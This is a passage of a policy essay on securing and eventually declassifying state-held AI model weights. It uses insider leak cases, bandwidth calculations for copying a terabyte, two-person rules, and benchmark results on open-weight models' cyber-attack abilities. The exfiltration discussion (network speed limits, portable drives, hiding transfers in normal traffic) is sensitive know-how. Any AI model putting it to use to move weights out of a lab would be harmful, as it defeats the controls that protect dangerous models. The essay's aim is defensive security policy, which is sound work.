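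This is the most worrying case for a national laboratory, because officials had accredited the network and it met all the agency's requirements at the time, but users shared administrator passwords and the controls on portable drives were ineffective. An inspector could approve a similar network for model weights unless the rules specifically prohibited password sharing and required effective controls on portable drives.

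The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder with the finished versions of the tools. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to move. A large weights file would also be harder to move because of its size.

Prosecutors said Schulte's theft cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) called the leaks largely inconsequential, since most were instruction manuals for old tools. The agency may have had to replace tools even if its enemies learned little from the manuals. Schulte's 40-year sentence also covers other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images, so it doesn't show the usual punishment for a leak.

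### Jack Teixeira and the ignored warnings

Jack Teixeira, who maintained classified workstations at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, received a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information in 2021. From about January 2022 he posted intelligence on Discord, first as typed text and later as photographs of documents. The Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* attributes the leaks to a wish to impress anonymous friends.

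Jack Teixeira ran hundreds of searches unrelated to his job. His superiors warned him twice, telling him not to take notes on intelligence and to stop his "deep dives" into it, but he kept his access. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* found that people in his unit knew he was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action. Investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was sharing it. They also criticised poor supervision of night shifts and a failure to pass on findings from his background investigation. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people.

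The Air Force concluded that staff had confused access to a system with need-to-know. Teixeira needed to repair the computers but didn't need to read the reports on them. An AI laboratory could easily make the same mistake by letting everyone who maintains a server read the weights stored there. The Lee and Teixeira cases also suggest that monitoring achieves little unless someone has the duty and authority to suspend a person's access after a warning.

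### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

The recent case most like a theft of weights involved Peter Williams, an Australian who was general manager of a US defence contractor. He stole eight components of hacking software meant only for the US government and its allies and sold them to a Russian broker. He received about $1.3 million, while the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million.

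Williams told the FBI in July 2025 that a thief could best avoid setting off alarms by downloading code from the secure network and moving it to a phone or portable drive. Two months later he admitted that he had used a portable drive himself, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*. A second Department of Justice announcement dates the thefts from April 2022 to August 2025, so if these dates are right, he was still stealing after the FBI asked him how someone might do it.

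Investigators were much faster to catch Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst who printed and photographed two Top Secret documents on 17 October 2024. The documents were on social media by the next day, and the FBI arrested him on 12 November. But he had already been leaking for months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison*. Publication seems to have exposed him, and investigators would not have that clue if a spy sold model weights privately.

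Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. The FBI began investigating him in March 2025 after he emailed a friendly foreign government offering secrets. It arrested him in May, and the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* announced the case the same day. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 (ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*).

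In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a software developer for a CIA contractor. The Department of Justice alleges in *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) that he obtained secrets far outside his duties and gave them to a romantic partner, who published them online. No court has yet tested these claims.

| Person | Main control that failed | From first known theft or leak to discovery | Sentence |
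|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Nobody followed up a monitoring alert | About six years | 278 days |
| Schulte | Removing his administrator rights didn't close a session he had secretly opened | Nearly 11 months | 40 years, including other crimes |
| Teixeira | Superiors warned him but left his access in place | About 15 months, to his arrest | 15 years |
| Peter Williams | He could copy files to a portable drive | More than three years | 87 months |
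| Rahman | He could print documents and take them out | Months, though only 26 days from the leak of 17 October to his arrest | 37 months |

### How often cleared people leak

About four million people have held US security clearances in recent years. If prosecutors charge 20 of them a year with leaking or spying, which is an order-of-magnitude guess, the annual rate is one person in 200,000.

The true rate of theft must be higher, because some thieves are never caught. Schulte's theft came to light only because WikiLeaks published the files. Prosecutors may also drop a case to avoid discussing secrets in court. But news coverage makes leaks seem more common than they are, because it includes dramatic arrests but not the millions of people who keep quiet. Some well-known cases may not be leaks. Lee appears on most lists of nuclear spy scandals, although nobody proved he gave the files to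 anyone.

No comparable figure exists for commercial AI laboratories. They can dismiss a suspect without telling the public, and they seldom reveal how many employees can read their weights. These records therefore cannot show whether cleared staff steal less often than uncleared staff.

Critics of classification can fairly argue that it fails against determined insiders. The system gave Lee, Schulte and Teixeira clearances and access to material that an outsider would have struggled to reach. Colleagues or software had flagged problems with each of them before investigators learned what they had taken.

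Defenders can reply that such failures are rare among millions of cleared people and that the system catches others in time. One example is Rowe, an engineer who worked for defence contractors for nearly 40 years. After several security violations and worrying remarks about Russia, his employer identified him as a possible insider threat and dismissed him. He later spoke to an undercover FBI agent, and a court sentenced him to more than ten years for attempted espionage, according to the Department of Justice.

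Both arguments are sound, but the low overall rate of leaks is less reassuring for model weights because a laboratory can lose its whole model in one theft, while an intelligence agency can lose a few hundred documents and still keep millions of others secret. The laboratory's administrators are also more tempting targets than the average clearance holder, so they probably face more recruitment attempts.

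The risk of theft depends heavily on how many people have access. If ten administrators can read the weights for five years, the guessed rate gives about a one in 4,000 chance of a theft. If prosecutors charge only one thief in every hundred, the chance rises to about one in 40. At that higher rate, a laboratory that gave 1,000 people access could expect two or three thefts in the same period.

### Moving a terabyte

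Weights are harder to leak than documents in one respect, because nobody can memorise or photograph a terabyte of numbers. Teixeira could type secrets from memory, and Rahman could carry them out on paper. The January 2026 case in the Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention* also involved printed documents. A single leaked page can do serious damage, whereas a small part of a weights file is nearly useless.

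However, a thief who steals the whole file doesn't need to know which parts matter, and copying it takes no more skill than copying a film.

The time it takes to send a file over a network is its size in bits divided by the connection's speed. One terabyte is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, so a laboratory that limits the speed at which data can leave its machines gets these minimum times:

| Speed limit | Time to send one terabyte |
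|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years |

These times assume the thief uses the entire connection. A thief who used only a tenth of it, to hide the file among normal traffic, would need ten times as long.

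A limit on outgoing data is useful only if the laboratory notices the theft before it finishes. Schulte's theft went unnoticed for 321 days. To make copying a terabyte take that long, the laboratory would have to limit outgoing data to about 290 kilobits a second. That is enough for roughly 180 people to receive answers at 50 tokens a second, which would be workable for a small research team but not for a large agency. To make the copying take six years, the time that passed in Lee's case, the limit would have to be about 42 kilobits a second, enough for only 26 people.

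A portable drive bypasses limits on network transfers. At one gigabyte a second, copying a terabyte takes less than 17 minutes. Each of Lee's tapes held 150 megabytes, so he would have needed nearly 6,700 of them for the same file. Faster, larger drives have removed most of the protection that a file's size used to provide. To restore it, a laboratory has to control every port, spare disk and backup as well as the network.

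### Two-person rules, short lists and prison

Under a two-person rule, nobody can copy the weights without a second authorised person's approval. If one administrator in a thousand were willing to steal the weights, and each decided independently, both members of a random pair would be willing only once in a million. Colleagues can persuade or deceive each other, so the actual benefit would be smaller but still considerable.

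The two-person rule would probably have stopped Schulte, who waited until he was alone, if the computer required two separate approvals. Shared passwords would have defeated the rule. It might not have stopped Lee, whose colleague helped him make tapes without knowing what was on them. It would also work poorly if the second person were a junior employee approving a request from someone like Peter Williams, who ran the company. The second approver should understand the request and be able to refuse it without risking their job.

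A short access list makes such a rule easier to administer and reduces the number of people a foreign service can try to recruit. The CIA's task force similarly recommended dividing up its hacking tools and the people who worked on them, and strictly enforcing need-to-know. But careless arrangements at a laboratory can give access to people who aren't on the list. Technicians who handle backups, for example, can often read everything stored in them.

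The threat of prison may deter people who want money or admiration, but it works less well on those who expect to escape abroad, believe the leak is morally right or don't think they'll be caught. The threat is also hard to judge because sentences vary widely. In December 2026, former national security adviser John Bolton received six months for sending classified information to relatives (Associated Press, *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison*, 2026), while Teixeira received 15 years.

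Secrecy can also hinder a prosecution. Reno and Freeh said they accepted a plea bargain in Lee's case partly because the judge's rulings would have exposed nuclear secrets at a public trial. Prosecutors could identify a stolen weights file without publishing it, but the defence might ask how dangerous the model was and whether people could already download something similar. The answers could depend on classified tests.

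Long sentences do not require classification either. Prosecutors charged Peter Williams only with stealing trade secrets, but his sentence was more than twice as long as Rahman's for leaking Top Secret documents.

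## Laser fusion, overclassification and how a model could be declassified

Even if nobody steals a secret model, officials must decide when to declassify it. American officials have often been slow to do this. They kept parts of laser fusion research secret until the early 1990s, by which time scientists abroad were already publishing many of the same results.

### What happened to laser fusion

In laser fusion, powerful beams compress and heat a tiny capsule of hydrogen until the atoms fuse and release energy. Researchers hope to build power stations that use this process. In direct drive, the beams hit the capsule itself. In indirect drive, they heat a small metal container, which gives off X-rays that compress the capsule. A hydrogen bomb also uses X-rays to compress its fuel, so officials were especially secretive about indirect drive.

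John Nuckolls, a weapons physicist at Livermore, began working on very small fusion explosions in the late 1950s. The Atomic Energy Commission's *WNP 35 Classification Bulletin Lasers and Thermonuclear Burn* (1970) listed research on imploding materials with lasers as classified. By then, people outside the weapons laboratories were having similar ideas. Keith Brueckner, a former weapons physicist, filed patents on laser fusion. According to Inverse, his filings led the government to declassify some of Nuckolls's early work.

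Nuckolls published the basic idea in *Nature* in 1972, but the details of indirect drive stayed secret for another two decades. *Review of ICF Article* (Sublette, 1995) reports that when the Livermore physicist John Lindl published a long survey of the field in 1995, 57 of its 266 references were to unpublished documents that had been classified until then. These documents included container designs and experimental results going back to the late 1970s.

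The decision to release this material came in December 1993, as part of Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's "openness initiative". Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that the announcement also gave a practical reason: researchers in other countries were publishing work that often duplicated earlier American results.

Nobody seems to have measured the harm the secrecy did. Foreign laboratories spent money rediscovering things that Livermore already knew, and American scientists couldn't take public credit for discovering them first. Outsiders also had trouble judging a large public programme. The National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990) put total spending since 1963 at $2.52 billion, but could print only unclassified excerpts from some of Livermore's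 research plans. It's harder to argue that secrecy delayed fusion, because no laser of the time was powerful enough to ignite the fuel.

Defenders of the secrecy had a serious case. The same review found that the basic physics of heating, imploding and burning a capsule is the same as in a nuclear weapon, and that a fifth of the experiments on Livermore's main laser in 1989 concerned weapons physics. But it also found that laser experiments alone were not an adequate basis for designing new weapons.

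The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) held that classification can't prevent a country from getting a first nuclear weapon but can make more advanced ones much slower and costlier to develop. It added that secrecy works best when all technically advanced countries maintain it. Scientists in Japan and Germany were openly discussing laser fusion, so by the end American secrecy probably protected only the details closest to bomb design.

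The review group also distinguished between kinds of secret. A rival can't work out a military plan independently, because it depends on what the planners chose to do, but a skilled rival can discover a scientific fact. Techniques fall in between, since a rival may find another way to get the same result. Model weights are a mixture of these kinds, because nobody will recreate the exact file, but secrecy protects the model's abilities only until someone else publishes an equally capable one.

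### Why officials classify too much

Marking a document as secret takes a few seconds, and some email systems fill in most of the marking automatically. An employee who classifies too little may lose their job or go to prison. The executive order also lets agencies discipline people who classify too much, but an unnecessary marking usually just inconveniences someone else, often a reviewer 25 years later.

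The office that writes a classified document doesn't pay for the person who later reviews it for declassification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* proposes making agencies spend an amount equal to 10% of their classification costs on declassification. It also proposes fining senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and rewarding staff who successfully challenge a classification marking.

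The 1997 review group thought that the born-secret rule for nuclear information encouraged overclassification, and it wanted the law to cover only data that the Energy Secretary had designated. Congress hasn't made that change. The group also blamed officials' "timidity" about declassifying information, since they couldn't reverse a mistaken release, and asked for a power to reclassify. Officials would also fear making an irreversible mistake by publishing model weights.

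### How much is overclassified?

Estimates of overclassification vary widely. In 2004 a senior Pentagon security official told Congress that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read shouldn't have been secret. Both figures were impressions from people who had read a lot of classified material, rather than measurements from a representative sample.

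Official statistics count classification decisions but don't show how many were unnecessary. The last government-wide count, for 2017, found 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 copied markings for each new decision. The government stopped publishing the count because agencies' data were so unreliable.

The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes more recent inspections. Inspectors found errors in 34% of 161 classified documents from five agencies. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure mostly measures careless paperwork. Eight of the nine classification guides they examined were also deficient in some way.

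The cost data are just as hard to use. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office couldn't tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed how they counted it.

### How secrets expire

An official who classifies something under the executive order must also decide when the secrecy will end. According to the eCFR, the official should first look for a date or event within ten years that could end it. If there isn't one, the normal period is ten years, and the usual maximum is 25 years. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for up to 75 years.

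| Route | Who can use it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Date set by the classifier | Nobody needs to act | Usually ten years or less, unless an official extends it |
| Automatic declassification | Nobody needs to act, but it covers only records of permanent historical value | 25 years, with exemptions |
| Classification challenge | People with authorised access | First reply due within 60 days |
| Mandatory declassification review | Anyone who can identify the document | Often years, if the agency refuses and the requester appeals |
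| Release of Restricted Data | The Energy Department, sometimes with other agencies | No automatic date |

A challenge can be as simple as asking in writing why something is secret, and agencies are not allowed to punish people who ask in good faith. But the appeals panel received and decided only one challenge in fiscal year 2024, from someone at the NSA, and upheld the classification.

The panel also decided 14 appeals from people whose requests for mandatory review had failed, and its staff closed another 44 without a decision. It received 34 new appeals and had about 1,200 waiting. If appeals kept arriving and closing at those rates, clearing the backlog would take 50 years. The panel released all or part of 26 of the 33 documents it considered. That suggests agencies often keep old documents secret too long, though people probably appeal mainly when they expect to win.

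A political official could also declassify a model. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, reported fears that an administration official with such broad power could expose intelligence secrets, including methods of breaking into computers. A sudden political release of model weights could be even worse, because it might happen before anyone has tested the model.

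### How fast open-weight models catch up

Ten years is a long time in AI. In July 2026, British and American government AI testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot then released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. One test asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Another was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

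| Test | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall exploit score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it wanted | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not stated | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two |

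The gap between open-weight and closed models looks small on the network test. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulation in two of ten attempts by early May, and an open-weight model came close to that result within three months. The gap looks much larger on the exploit test, where Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in.

The testers called these results preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from the exploit test alone. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards, which is the right comparison for theft. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is real but narrowing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a British finding that the gap shrank during 2026.

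Even if open-weight models were two years behind, a ten-year classification would keep a model secret for eight years after people could download an equally dangerous one.

### A release rule for state-held models

Officials could replace the ten-year date with a rule based on what anyone can already download:

1. When officials classify a model, they write down which dangerous abilities justify the secrecy and choose at least two tests for each.
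2. Every six months, testers run those tests on the best open-weight models, after giving them good tools and some further training.
3. If open-weight models match the secret model on every listed ability at two reviews in a row, officials declassify it. Only the head of the agency can stop this, by giving written reasons to an outside inspector.
4. Any copy that contains secret data stays secret for as long as the data do.

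The original ten-year date would remain as a limit in case open-weight models never caught up.

Suppose a national laboratory finishes the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier examples in January 2027. It can break into well-defended networks, and tests show it also gives useful help in designing dangerous viruses. Officials classify it as Secret. The laboratory then trains a second version on Secret naval reports, some of which must stay secret until 2051. The scores below are invented, and each is an average of the tests for that ability.

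| Review | Writing exploits | Attacking networks | Virus design | Decision on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret model's score | 50% | 65% | 40% | |
| Best open-weight score, July 2027 | 30% | 40% | 15% | Keep secret |
| January 2028 | 44% | 66% | 20% | Keep secret |
| July 2028 | 55% | 74% | 29% | Keep secret |
| January 2029 | 63% | 80% | 41% | First match |
| July 2029 | 70% | 86% | 47% | Declassify |

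The original model becomes public after two and a half years instead of ten. The naval version stays secret until 2051, unless officials release the reports earlier. If the laboratory had trained the naval version on Restricted Data, it would have no set date for declassification.

#### Where the rule could fail

A rule based only on network attacks would have released the model in July 2028, a year early, when open-weight models were still much worse at virus design. Kimi K3's results show that this could easily happen.

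Small tests can mislead as well. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 38% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts, so Kimi K3's one success and GPT-5.5's two don't show which was better. Testers would need about 100 attempts per model to be reasonably sure of differences of 15 percentage points or more.

The rule also can't account for abilities that nobody has thought to test. If someone discovers one after publication, officials can't take the weights back. The government may reclassify properly released information only if it is "reasonably recoverable", which normally means that officials know most of the people who have it and can contact them. They couldn't do that for a file on thousands of computers. The laboratory should therefore give outside researchers supervised access for a few months between declassification and publication.

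Publishing the original could also endanger the naval version, because it would give the base model to anyone who had already stolen the adapter or the fine-tuned weights. Before publishing, the laboratory should check that none of these files is missing. If one is, the laboratory may have to keep the original private even after it is declassified.

Officials may not follow the rule. They could list abilities so vague that no one could show an open-weight model matches them, or the agency head could object every time. The reviews would also need their own staff, because an appeals panel that decides 14 cases a year couldn't handle them. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the open-weight models used for comparison would stop improving, and the secret model would probably stay secret for the full ten years.

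Supporters of secrecy could object that an outdated model is still dangerous. The 1997 review group made a similar point about old weapons technology, which terrorists may find useful long after the US military has replaced it. This is a good reason to keep a model classified until open-weight models match it, but a weak reason to keep it classified much longer, since a terrorist could then download an equally useful model.

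### Safety checks and public accountability

Secrecy would keep outsiders from checking a state-held model, as it would have with Apertus. The Kimi K3 assessment was useful partly because its methods and limits were published, so others could argue about them. The government has since withheld its test results even for commercial models.

Secrecy can also hide harm. O'Leary's initiative revealed that the government had concealed a fifth of all US nuclear tests, including some that released radiation into the environment. A secret model used to choose targets or investigate people could make mistakes for years without the victims knowing a model was involved.

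Declassification may not be enough to fix this. The Public Interest Declassification Board is still pressing for the release of important 9/11 records, nearly 25 years after the attacks. Agencies can also refuse to publish unclassified material. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a 2026 proposal to let the defence secretary withhold controlled unclassified information (CUI). If it were adopted, a laboratory could declassify a model but keep its test records from the public by labelling them CUI.

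It would be better for agencies to announce that a secret model exists, what they use it for, who tests it and whether it passed its latest safety checks. This would give foreign governments some information, and repeated announcements that a model was still secret would suggest that it was still ahead. For most models, that seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of letting Congress and the public know what to ask about. For a few intelligence programmes, the agency might reasonably tell only the congressional committees that oversee it.

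### Could machines do the reviewing?

AI already helps the State Department review documents for declassification. The department began a trial in 2022 and had used the system to review 450,000 diplomatic cables by June 2024.

Such tools can make serious mistakes. Gelbard and Hamilton, in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, trained language models to predict the original markings of declassified documents. The best model missed nearly 30% of the Top Secret ones. The experiment was small, and newer models would probably do better. But a model trained on past markings will also learn to overclassify, because its training counts the original official's decision as correct.

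AI could help with the naval version by tracking which of the two million reports were still secret and when the last classification was due to expire, but reading documents faster wouldn't show whether a weights file was safe to release. AI could be more useful for running the six-monthly tests, which involve thousands of repetitive attempts. People should still make the final decision to publish, after someone outside the laboratory has checked the tests.
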